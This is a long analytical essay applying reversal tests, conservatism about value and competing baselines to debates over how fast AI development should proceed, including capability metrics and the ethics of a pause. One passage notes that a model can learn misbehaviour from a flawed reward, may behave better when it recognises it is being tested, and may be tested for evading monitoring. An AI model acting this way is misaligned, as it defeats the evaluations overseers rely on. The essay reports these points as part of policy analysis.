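A slight slowdown that became permanent would be far less dangerous than a permanent pause. With a 10% slowdown, progress that would have taken ten years would take about eleven. People who fear a permanent ban also have a reason to want advanced AI before any government can impose one, which favours acceleration over the present pace.

### Several speeds instead of one

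Capabilities, safety research and the deployment of finished systems can speed up or slow down separately, at least to some extent, but all these arguments treat AI as having a single speed. In 2002 Bostrom proposed that people should speed up technologies that reduce the worst risks and slow down those that increase them, a principle he called "differential technological development".

Asking only whether AI as a whole should go faster or slower can be misleading. Suppose that speeding up safety research by 1% would bring a benefit of 3 units and speeding up capabilities by 1% would do 3 units of harm. Speeding up or slowing down both by 1% would have no net effect, but speeding up safety research by 1% while slowing capabilities by 1% would bring a benefit of 6 units. Someone who considered only the overall pace of AI would miss this option and might conclude that the current pace was as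 good as any nearby.

The reversal test reveals more when people apply it separately to the speed of AI capabilities, safety research and product releases. Someone who says the pace of AI is about right may be thinking only of capabilities, or only of how quickly new products reach the public. Hardly anyone thinks slightly faster safety research would be bad, apart from the money and researchers it would take from other work.

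Quintin Pope, who took part in the 2023 debate, is hard to place on a scale from slow to fast because pace is not his concern. He thinks the biggest threat from AI is that it will concentrate power in the hands of dictators or corporations. According to Alexander, Pope would support rules that help small companies catch up with big ones or that limit uses of AI that concentrate power, but he would oppose rules that entrust AI to a few supposedly safer companies. The rules he would support might speed up much of the industry, while those he would oppose might slow it down.

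It may be hard to change one speed without changing the others. Belrose argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. In her view, much of the theorising before such models existed was wrong, led the field into dead ends, and still confuses it. The researcher Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom, writing in that period, got some things right and even described something like the direction research later took. Slower deployment might have a similar drawback, since people learn to cope with powerful AI partly by living with weaker versions.

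In the example above, a 1% cut in the speed of capabilities is worth 3 units if safety research doesn't slow. If the cut also slows safety research by 0.5%, it is worth only 1.5 units, and if it slows safety research by more than 1%, the cut does harm. Much of the disagreement between Belrose and supporters of a pause is about how much slowing capabilities would also slow safety research, and knowing the overall speed of AI progress can't settle that.

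### Preserving what already exists

Someone might also say that existing things deserve loyalty simply because they exist and are valuable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with a case in which Michelangelo has carved *David* from a unique material and could destroy it to make a more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, he should keep *David*, because a person who would happily make the exchange cares only about the amount of beauty in the world and not about the statue. Cohen also thought that people can reasonably value a thing because of their own connection with it, as a bride may value her wedding dress. He accepted that a large enough improvement could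 justify replacing something, though people should still mourn the loss.

The philosopher Jacob Nebel used this idea to answer the reversal test in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). He uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, justified or not, and argues that it is sometimes fully rational. For instance, raising human intelligence and lowering it might both damage existing ways of life. If those ways of life are valuable, there is some reason to oppose both changes, even if human intelligence is not at its best level. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may outweigh the loss. In the earlier condition for staying put, the loss would count towards both *d* and *u*.

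The pace of AI does not seem to deserve such loyalty. Nebel applies Cohen's principle to practices and traditions as well as objects, so a tradition of scientific research might qualify. But that tradition has survived at many different speeds, and a 5% change would not destroy it. Nebel also describes a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would see no reason for Parliament to refuse merely because driving on the left is the status quo. A rate of progress seems much more like a side of the road than like a statue that people value for its own sake.

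The present pace is also very new, only months old if Amodei is right about the jump in the summer of 2026. Pugh and colleagues point out that if Michelangelo had just finished his *Eve* and wanted to replace her with something even better, the case for keeping her would be much weaker than the case for keeping *David*, which people have admired for centuries.

*Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book that contains Cohen's essay, identifies another idea in his conservatism, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them. This might apply to a child's character or the human body, but it hardly applies to the speed of an industry, which people already shape by investing in it, regulating it or working for it.

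Cohen's principle is more useful for judging what AI does to the world. Even at a steady pace, AI keeps changing the world, and existing crafts, professions and institutions may disappear as a result. Someone who values them has a reason to want AI developed, or at least deployed, more slowly. Extinction would destroy every valuable thing people have made, which gives them a further reason for caution.

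However, Nebel observes that maintaining the status quo sometimes destroys valuable things, and he counts individual people among the things worth preserving. Pugh and colleagues likewise think Cohen's principle gives some reason to extend the lives of existing people rather than replace them with a new generation. Since so many people die each day, a follower of Cohen might want medical AI to develop as fast as possible and want AI to transform everything else much more slowly, in which case no single pace would satisfy them.

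Another kind of conservatism is concerned with change itself. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, defends a version in the tradition of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, and derives it from scepticism about how much people can know. Such a sceptic could care directly about the rate of change, because people need time to notice and correct their mistakes. But this reasoning only supports an upper limit on the pace and gives no reason to object to a slower one. After the Hugging Face attack, the sceptic might well conclude that the present pace already exceeds that limit.

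## The double reversal test applied to AI speed

People often defend the present pace of AI development by citing the drawbacks and risks of changing it. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test, a two-stage version of their reversal test, to keep status quo bias out of judgments about these drawbacks and risks.

### The poisoned water

In their example, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage in the whole population gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly enough to offset the damage, and surely people should take it.

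Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish. As people recover from the damage, the therapy will leave them more intelligent than they were before the disaster. They could prevent this by pouring poison into the water or having brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord think that would be absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

But this answer is awkward for anyone who opposes raising intelligence today. Once the poison has gone, people can choose between the old level of intelligence and a higher one, which is the same choice they have today. If the higher level would be better then, it should also be better now.

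In its general form, the test applies to someone who thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad. They imagine that a natural factor is about to move the quantity in one direction, and ask whether to offset the change. If they would offset it, they then imagine that the factor is about to disappear, and ask whether to undo the offset. If they would not undo it, there is "a strong prima facie case" for intervening in the same way today, even though there is nothing to offset.

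Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to ageing. Suppose an environmental hazard threatened to shorten healthy lives, and people compensated by slowing ageing. When the hazard disappeared, hardly anyone would take up heavy smoking to keep their healthy lives from getting longer.

The test separates two senses of "status quo", which can mean the present value of a quantity or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two usually coincide, so it is hard to tell which one a person is attached to. But when the poison arrives, and again when it leaves, people can keep their present intelligence only by intervening. If someone takes the therapy and later doesn't undo it, the obvious explanation is that they think more intelligence is better. Simple aversion to intervening can't explain why they took the therapy, and simple attachment to their present level can't explain why they later let it change.

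Someone facing the simple reversal test can reply that change would be too disruptive or too risky. In the double test, the second decision already includes these concerns. If more intelligent people would need new school curricula, they would still need them after the poison vanished, and any unknown dangers of high intelligence would still be present. A person who still wants to leave the therapy alone has weighed all this in a single judgment, without having to quantify each drawback.

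The test does not always favour change. Bostrom and Ord imagine people taking growth hormone to counter something that would otherwise make everyone shorter. When the threat ends, people might sensibly stop taking the hormone, because continuing would make them taller than before and the drawbacks of that would outweigh the benefits.

### Two illustrations with AI

The two cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. In both, today's pace of AI development is 10 units a year, and the person taking the test thinks either 8 or 12 would be worse.

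In the first case, a shortage of electricity or chips cuts the pace. Real shortages already limit the growth of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, predicted in November 2026 that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and considers power grids a worse bottleneck than AI chips. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expected the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists gas turbines, transformers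 and transmission lines as bottlenecks.

So far, these shortages have slowed the growth of data centres without stopping it. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The illustration therefore uses a worse shortage that would cut the pace of AI development from 10 to 8. A government could offset the shortage by approving power stations and grid connections faster. The IEA already recommends quicker permits, though for reliable and affordable electricity rather than faster AI.

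Suppose the person taking the test agrees, and the new rules bring the pace back to 10. Years later, manufacturers are about to catch up with demand and end the shortage. The pace will then rise to 12 unless the government slows permits again. Few people would want to bring back delays on purpose. If this person wouldn't either, the test gives them a strong case for speeding up permits today, even without a shortage.

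In the second case, AI that automates AI research raises the pace. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* feared this, though they wrote that it is hard to predict how much progress would speed up. One of them, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, thought that even at the current pace, new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse every couple of weeks. He worried that work to reduce the risks might not keep up.

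Suppose automation would raise the pace from 10 to 12, and a speed limit would bring it back to 10. The limit could be Amodei's waiting period before a company uses a powerful new model to build the next one. Later the boost runs out, perhaps because the AI researchers have found all the easy improvements. If the waiting period stays, the pace will fall to 8. Someone who has come to value the extra time for safety checks might still want regulators to keep the waiting period. Under the test, that person then has a strong case for introducing it today, before automation has raised the pace.

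| Situation | Pace in the shortage case | Pace in the automation case |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 |
| The outside factor arrives and nobody responds | 8 | 12 |
| Someone offsets it | 10 | 10 |
| The factor ends and the offset stays | 12 | 8 |
| The factor ends and someone undoes the offset | 10 | 10 |

The results depend on how the offset works. The gene therapy was permanent, so it kept working after the poison was gone. A speed limit that banned any pace above 10 would have no effect once the boost ran out, so there would be nothing to undo and the test could not continue. Amodei's waiting period falls in between. It applies only when a company has developed a significantly more capable model, so it would take effect less often if progress slowed.

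The therapy also did only one thing, whereas slow permits can delay homes, hospitals and factories as well as AI. A person might refuse to bring back slow permits for that reason alone. It would be fairer to imagine rules that speed up permits only for AI data centres, and ask whether those rules should end with the shortage.

### When the test recommends both speeding up and slowing down

If the same person would offset the outside factor in both cases and never undo the offset, the test gives them equally strong reasons to raise the pace to 12 today and to lower it to 8.

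Their answers also rank the three speeds in opposite orders, so the answers can't all be based on the pace alone. In the shortage case they prefer 10 to 8, and later 12 to 10. In the automation case they prefer 10 to 12, and later 8 to 10.

Most people with a firm view would not have this difficulty. Someone who wants faster AI would offset the shortage, keep the quick permits and never agree to a waiting period. Someone who wants slower AI might welcome the shortage, and would introduce the waiting period and keep it. Someone who thinks 10 is best would undo the offset in both cases, which is consistent, but they would still have to answer the simple reversal test.

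Status quo bias and omission bias, both found in experiments, could together produce the contradictory answers. Status quo bias would make a person protect the present pace when something threatens it, and omission bias would then make them leave in place whatever measure they had introduced.

But an unbiased person could also give these answers, because the test takes no account of what it costs to undo the offset. Let *G* be the total effect of moving to the new pace, including the cost of adapting to it. Let *c* be the cost of introducing the measure and *r* the cost of undoing it. Introducing the measure today is worthwhile only if

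*G* > *c*

but keeping it after the outside factor has gone is worthwhile whenever

*G* > −*r*

If *G* lies between −*r* and *c*, it is right to keep the measure later and wrong to introduce it today.

Suppose that 10 really is the best pace and that moving to either 8 or 12 would make things worse by 1 unit. Suppose also that introducing either measure does half a unit of harm and undoing it does 3. Offsetting the outside factor then makes sense, because it does half a unit of harm and prevents 1. Leaving the offset in place afterwards also makes sense, because undoing it would do 3 units of harm and gain only 1. A person who reasoned this way would give all four contradictory answers without any bias. If they then followed the test's advice today, they would lose one and a half units whichever way they changed the pace.

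The poisoned water example largely avoids this problem because the therapy is affordable and adding poison to water is presumably cheap. With AI, the costs could be much larger. A government that withdrew quick permits might have to compensate investors who had relied on them. Lifting a waiting period should be cheaper, since regulators need only stop enforcing it, but they might fear being unable to reinstate it if progress sped up again.

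Bostrom and Ord consider one such difference. By the time the poison vanished, people would be used to the idea of enhancement and might feel less uncomfortable about it. They doubt this would matter much. It might matter more for AI, because by the time the boost ran out, regulators would have trained their inspectors and companies would have planned their work around the waiting period, and keeping such a system is easier than creating one.

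Changing the default is one way to separate bias from these costs. Suppose the quick permits and the waiting period both expired automatically when the outside factor ended, so that keeping either required a new vote. Someone who would refuse to repeal them but would let them expire is probably not responding to the pace of AI. They may be following the default, or they may think repeal has costs that expiry does not. Someone who would renew the permits but let the waiting period expire apparently wants faster AI.

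Bostrom and Ord suggest that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, perhaps because people have more practice thinking about economic policy and are less biased about it. If they are right, the answers about permits may be more reliable than those about automated research, which nobody has had to regulate before.

Repeating the test gives more information than running it once. Bostrom and Ord use repetition to answer the objection that enhancing people directly would set a dangerous precedent. They imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than today. They then ask at what point anyone should have stopped, and for intelligence they evidently expect no good answer.

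Suppose AI development goes through five shortages in a row, each offset by quicker permits that stay in force after the shortage ends. The pace would rise from 10 to 20. If development instead got five temporary boosts from automation, each offset by a waiting period that outlasted the boost, the pace would fall from 10 to zero. Almost everyone would probably want to undo an offset at some point in one of these series. If undoing it would cause little disruption, that point shows roughly which pace they consider too fast or too slow.

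### Differences between poisoned water and AI

A person's intelligence is a level, whereas the pace of AI is a rate, so its effects accumulate. After five years at a pace of 10, AI systems are 50 units more capable than at the start. Someone might think that a pace of 12 is fine for today's systems but reckless for those of 2031. They might also think the opposite, if they expect safety research to have caught up by then. Either way, their decision about permits in 2031 need not apply to the systems of 2026.

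Accumulation also makes the status quo harder to restore. If quicker permits take a year to have any effect, the pace then returns to 10, but AI remains 2 units behind where it would have been. Catching up would take a year at a pace of 12. An imagined shortage of only a few weeks would avoid these complications, but nobody could build a power station in that time.

Another difference is that people will have learned something by the time the outside factor ends. They may have found that the waiting period gave safety researchers the time they needed, or that it achieved nothing. Anthropic's promised trial of a 14-day wait might provide some such evidence. A good result would be a reason to keep a waiting period, but it would not show that it was wise to introduce one without that evidence.

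This objection is weaker than it seems, because the person taking the test has to answer with today's knowledge. If they expect the evidence to favour a waiting period, they already have some reason to want one. If they have no idea what the evidence will show, it can't explain why they would keep the waiting period.

Bostrom and Ord's test also refers to a natural factor, whereas the factors that affect AI are largely human choices. According to the IEA, communities are pushing back against data centres. If computing power is scarce because residents don't want a data centre nearby, a government that overrides them is taking sides in a dispute, not repairing the effects of an accident. Automated research is even more clearly a choice, because the companies that a waiting period would restrain could automate less.

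If only consequences matter, a pace of 8 is equally good or bad whether a drought or a planning committee caused it. But unlike the poison in the original test, people react to an offset. Investors who expect quick permits may order more chips, which could push the pace above 10. Companies that expect a waiting period may invest less in automation or hide how much they automate. Offsetting the outside factor exactly may therefore be impossible. It is also unclear what would happen "if nobody intervened", because if the government does nothing, the companies automate their research and the pace rises, but if the companies also leave their methods alone, it does not.

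Finally, Bostrom and Ord concede that the distinction between acting and allowing might make a moral difference between the two situations, even when the consequences are the same. A government that speeds up permits today to get faster AI causes the higher pace, while one that leaves its permit rules alone after a shortage arguably only allows it. Someone who gives weight to this distinction could keep the quick permits and still oppose accelerating AI today without being biased. But they would have to explain why the second government is only allowing the higher pace, given that it wrote the rules that made it possible.

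## Three baselines for calling something a slowdown

A law could slow AI development and still leave it going faster than it does today. Whether people call the law a slowdown depends on what they compare it with, and arguments about AI use three baselines:

- The current pace carried forward. AI keeps improving at today's rate. This baseline requires recent measurements of the most advanced systems and a way to extend the trend.
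- No further development. The most advanced systems stay as capable as they are today. This requires a measurement of today's systems but no forecast.
- The counterfactual trajectory. AI develops as it would have without the law. This requires a forecast, including an estimate of how much AI will speed up its own development.

### A rule that is both fast and slow

Suppose AI capability on some measure is 1 today and doubles every six months. If AI took over AI research, capability would double every three months, but a rule limits it to one doubling every four months.

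| Course of development | Doublings a year | Level after one year | Level after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further development | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Current pace | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| With the rule | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| Counterfactual (no rule) | 4 | 16 | 256 |

After a year under the rule, AI is twice as capable as the current pace would have made it, so the rule looks like an acceleration. But AI is half as capable as it would have been without the rule, so the rule also looks like a slowdown. AI is also eight times as capable as it is today, which is a large advance.

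The differences seem smaller in months. With the rule, AI reaches a level of 8 after twelve months, three months later than the nine it would have taken without the rule. At the current pace, it would have taken 18 months.

The rule slows AI only if the forecast is right. Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns to research might hold progress to its current rate even as AI does more of the work. AI would then reach a level of 4 after a year with or without the rule. Someone who expects this has little reason to fear the rule, apart from the cost of administering it. This example illustrates Mowshowitz's argument in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most sincere disagreements about AI policy come down to how fast people expect AI to progress.

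AI companies have the best evidence about the counterfactual, but they keep much of it secret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways anyway, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it.

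The counterfactual also depends on which measure people are judging. If Anthropic would keep its experimental 14-day waiting period anyway, a law requiring 60 days would add 46 days to its wait, but it would add 60 for a company that doesn't wait at all.

Finally, a slowdown this year can cause an acceleration next year. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies under a limit might keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up quickly once the limit ends. Suppose the rule in the example ended after a year, and three months later companies had caught up to where they would have been without it. Capability would rise from 8 to 32 in those three months, doubling twice instead of once. Larsen et al. think the delay would still be worthwhile unless the faster progress later did more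 harm than the extra time did good.

### What "the current pace" means

In the example, capability rose from 0.5 to 1 over the past six months. If "the current pace" means the same gain every six months, capability will be 2 in a year. If it means the same doubling every six months, capability will be 4. If it means repeating last year's total gain, from 0.25 to 1, capability will be 1.75. People who promise to "keep the current pace" could therefore have very different levels of capability in mind.

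Which of these looks like steady progress depends partly on the measure. One popular measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one number, much as IQ does. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, observes that progress looks like a shallow straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on the time horizon. He argues that the two graphs show essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. If so, the time horizon keeps doubling when the ECI gains the same number of points each year, and the ECI rises more and more slowly when the time horizon gains the same number of hours each year.

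Lewis doubts that any existing measure can show how much better one model is than another. The ECI has an arbitrary zero, so doubling a score doesn't mean doubling capability, just as 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The size of an ECI point also depends on the S-shaped curve that the index assumes when it converts test scores into capability. With that curve, a model scoring 88% on a test comes out three units above one scoring 27%, but a different curve would give a different gap. The time horizon does have a natural zero, but if it measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. So "eight times as capable" makes sense as a claim about the length of tasks, but perhaps not about capability in general.

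The choice of period also matters. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, considers what would happen if time horizons doubled every month, though its author thinks this unlikely. Seven months of such progress would raise a time horizon of 87 hours to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Fist and Khan give a longer-term doubling time of seven months, which would raise it to only 174 hours in that time, or about a month of full-time work.

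Even whether progress has sped up depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, including the ECI and the time horizon. The speed-up came with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Progress in other areas, such as legal advice, may not have sped up by the same amount.

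A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the 2024 acceleration at 90% on the ECI but only 40% on the time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Why the measure matters for a speed limit

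A speed limit needs a measure that companies can check but not easily manipulate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and companies can measure it before the riskier later stages of training.

Measured by perplexity, though, OpenAI hardly made progress for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time through later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A law that held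 progress to its January 2026 pace would therefore have been very strict by the summer. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern results from how OpenAI measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compares loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models (lower loss is better).

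| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

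Anthropic's models show a similar mismatch. The index rose by 4.7 points from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while loss fell by 0.002 and then by 0.011. The two index gains were nearly equal, but the second drop in loss was more than five times as large as the first.

Kaplan also worries that companies could manipulate loss. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, whereas scoring worse on the capability index would usually mean selling a worse product or lying. In an extreme example from Larsen and his co-authors, a model that never uses the letter "Z" could be very capable but have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

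A limit on loss could make AI more dangerous if companies responded with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a model can learn to misbehave from a badly designed reward in just one. Kaplan reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests. He calls this finding preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model may also have been the best at noticing that it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does. This seems sensible, but a rule with several measures also needs a way to handle conflicting results.

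Computing power is easier to audit, but it may be a poor measure of capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that laws in California and New York use to identify frontier models. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever crossing that threshold.

Even "no further development" is not a simple baseline, because companies have unreleased models. In November 2026, Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on the company's index, and its best internal model scored 186.3. If Anthropic stopped all training but released the internal model, the public would see a clear advance during a pause.

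### Which baselines people use

Dean Ball and many other signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have in mind a slowdown that would leave progress much faster than today's. Like the rule in the example, it is a slowdown only relative to the counterfactual trajectory. *Pacing the Frontier* seems to use the same baseline, since its concern is that automated research will speed progress up.

Amodei is less clear. His phrase "progress will still seem fast" could mean faster than today, or slower than today but fast by the standards of other technologies. The speed limit in his second essay doesn't settle this, because it restricts how soon companies can use a new model for research and sets no target for capability. How fast AI would improve under the limit depends on how much progress would have sped up without it.

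Forecasters at the AI Futures Project usually compare policies with the counterfactual, so Lifland describes Amodei's waiting period as a delay in months rather than a percentage cut in today's pace. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on improving AI capabilities. It estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Someone who doesn't expect an intelligence explosion can't use that estimate to judge how much the cap would slow AI.

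People who want an immediate pause can state their aim, a pace of zero, without a forecast, but they need a forecast to say how much progress the pause would prevent. In the example, a one-year pause prevents a fourfold improvement relative to the current pace and a sixteenfold improvement relative to the counterfactual.

Two supporters of caution have compared AI to a car, using different baselines. Daniel Eth says pacing lets the car keep its present speed of 65 miles per hour, but rules out attaching a rocket engine that would take it to 10,000, at least unless the driver can turn the engine off. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines driving at 90 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver needs to stop. But if AI is speeding up as Amodei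 believes, Häggström's comparison makes the offer look better than it is, because the car may be on its way to 200 and a 14-day wait might only hold it to 190.

Some critics, such as Fist and Khan, call "pacing" vague. They would define it as identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and moving resources from those into safety work and useful applications. They think that, with good preparation, AI could then improve faster than it does today. Their definition makes it clearer what companies should do, but it leaves open how fast capabilities should improve.

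It is also hard to define what a rule should restrict. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest definition would cover everything AI companies do, including safety research. They propose a narrower one that still errs toward covering too much, since companies would try to relabel their work to avoid the limit. Such a rule can reduce the resources going into AI without agreement on a measure of capability, but people would still need one to tell how much the rule had slowed progress.

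### How a baseline turns a gain into a loss

The level of 8 in the example is 7 above today's level, 4 above the current-pace baseline and 8 below the counterfactual. People who welcome more capable AI might be pleased or disappointed by it, depending on which baseline they use. People who fear more capable AI would see a level of 8 as more dangerous than today's AI but safer than the counterfactual.

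The language of the debate often implies a baseline. Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", which counts benefits that nobody has yet as a loss. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the option to "buy time", which describes a delay as a gain. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the statement, one person compares opponents of pacing to children who can see their Christmas presents under the tree and won't wait until February. The children don't own the presents yet, but they expect them, so a delay feels like a loss.

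If people are loss averse, these differences should affect what they choose. Suppose someone thinks that each extra unit of capability brings 1 unit of benefit and 1 unit of danger. On the merits, they should be indifferent between all levels of AI capability. Now suppose they give losses twice the weight of gains. If capability rises 3 units above their baseline, they count 3 units of extra benefit and 6 of extra danger, for a total of −3. If it falls 3 units below, they count 3 units of extra safety and 6 of lost benefit, again for a total of −3. The table shows how they would rate three policies after a year.

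| Policy and resulting level | Baseline: today (1) | Baseline: current pace (4) | Baseline: counterfactual (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (1) | 0 | −3 | −15 |
| Rule (8) | −7 | −4 | −8 |
| No rule (16) | −15 | −12 | 0 |

Loss aversion makes this person choose whichever policy comes closest to their baseline. They would favour a pause if the baseline were today's AI, and oppose any restriction if it were the counterfactual. If it were the current pace (4), they would narrowly prefer the pause (1) to the rule (8), because 1 is closer to 4 than 8 is.

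If people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, changing the baseline would change the minds only of those who think the benefits and dangers of extra capability are within a factor of two of each other, though that may include much of the public. People who think the benefits are more than twice as large as the dangers would prefer more capability from any baseline, and people who think the dangers are more than twice as large as the benefits would always prefer less.

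The surveys and polls on AI speed do not test this prediction, because the 2023 survey of researchers measured every speed against the current one and the 2026 polls gave no baseline. Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment suggests that changing the baseline could matter, but people may have firmer opinions about AI than about an imaginary disease.

A direct experiment would give everyone the same facts about today's AI, the current pace, the forecast and the effect of a proposed rule. Everyone needs the same forecast because otherwise changing the baseline would also tell some people that faster progress was coming. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to read one of three summaries of the rule's effect: it makes AI eight times as capable as today, twice as capable as the current pace would, or half as capable as it would otherwise be. Everyone would then say whether they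 supported the rule.

Half of each group should read about capability in terms of benefits, such as the number of diseases AI could help to cure, and half in terms of dangers, such as the number of computer systems it could break into. If loss aversion affects the answers, comparing the rule with the counterfactual should reduce support among people who read about benefits and increase it among those who read about dangers. A dislike of the word "half" would reduce support among both. With six groups of about 390 people each, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% support in one group and 60% in another. The total of about 2,300 people is only slightly more than AP-NORC polled in September 2026.

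## Whether a pause does harm or allows it

If a pause in AI development delays a cure, some patients will die waiting for it. The people who ordered the pause may have killed those patients, let them die, or done them no harm at all. Arguments about this often confuse two questions. The first is whether a patient is worse off, which depends on what we compare her condition with (the baseline for harm). The second is whether the people who ordered the pause did something to her or merely failed to help, which depends on what counts as not intervening (the baseline for inaction).

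An imaginary patient, Ana, will die in June 2031 unless doctors can cure her disease. If AI development continued without a pause, the cure would arrive in January 2031. If AI improved only at its 2026 pace, the cure would arrive in January 2033, and if AI stopped improving for good, the cure would never arrive. A one-year pause goes ahead, which delays the cure until January 2032, and Ana dies.

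### Whether the patient is worse off

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *What it means for an event to harm* describes this as traditionally the more prominent of the two leading accounts of harming. Without the pause, doctors would have cured Ana five months before the disease could kill her. If she would then have lived another 30 years, the pause deprived her of those years, so it harmed her.

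This account compares the pause with whatever would have happened without it. Ana would also have died if AI had kept progressing at its 2026 pace, but that doesn't matter if AI was going to speed up. Someone who doubts the speed-up should still conclude that the pause harms people, though different people. On their forecast, the pause delays the cure from January 2033 to January 2034, so it harms patients who die during 2033.

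The account implies that harm is very common. A stranger who doesn't give you £1,000 leaves you worse off than if he had, yet few people would say he harmed you. Similarly, if a government could have brought the cure forward to 2030 by doubling its research budget, not doing so left everyone who died of the disease that year worse off. Opponents of a pause who rely on this account must therefore say that failing to speed AI up harms patients too. De Villiers-Botha (2018) reports in *Harm* that the philosopher Ben Bradley thought the account was the most plausible one available but fatally flawed, partly because of cases like these.

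Bradley's other reason was pre-emption, in which a second cause would have produced the same result if the first had not. Suppose a company pauses, and the government would have ordered a pause the next day if it hadn't. Ana would have died either way, so the company's decision did not make her worse off. The government did not harm her either, because it never gave the order. Or suppose the cure needs the work of two companies and both stop. Ana would still have died if only one of them had stopped. Some philosophers reply that the two decisions together harmed her, although neither did so alone.

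The number of victims of a pause depends heavily on what everyone else would have done. In a race, a company that stops alone may make few patients worse off, because its rivals carry on. Suppose the disease kills 1,000 people a day. If one company's pause delays the cure by three days, 3,000 more people die, whereas a ban that delays it by a year leads to 365,000 more deaths.

Alastair Norcross concludes that an act harms someone only relative to a stated alternative. The pause was worse for Ana than uninterrupted development, but no worse than a permanent ban. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary idea that an act can simply harm a person. Debates about AI would improve if people spoke as Norcross suggests, because they would have to name their baseline, but they would still have to work out which comparison matters when deciding whom to blame.

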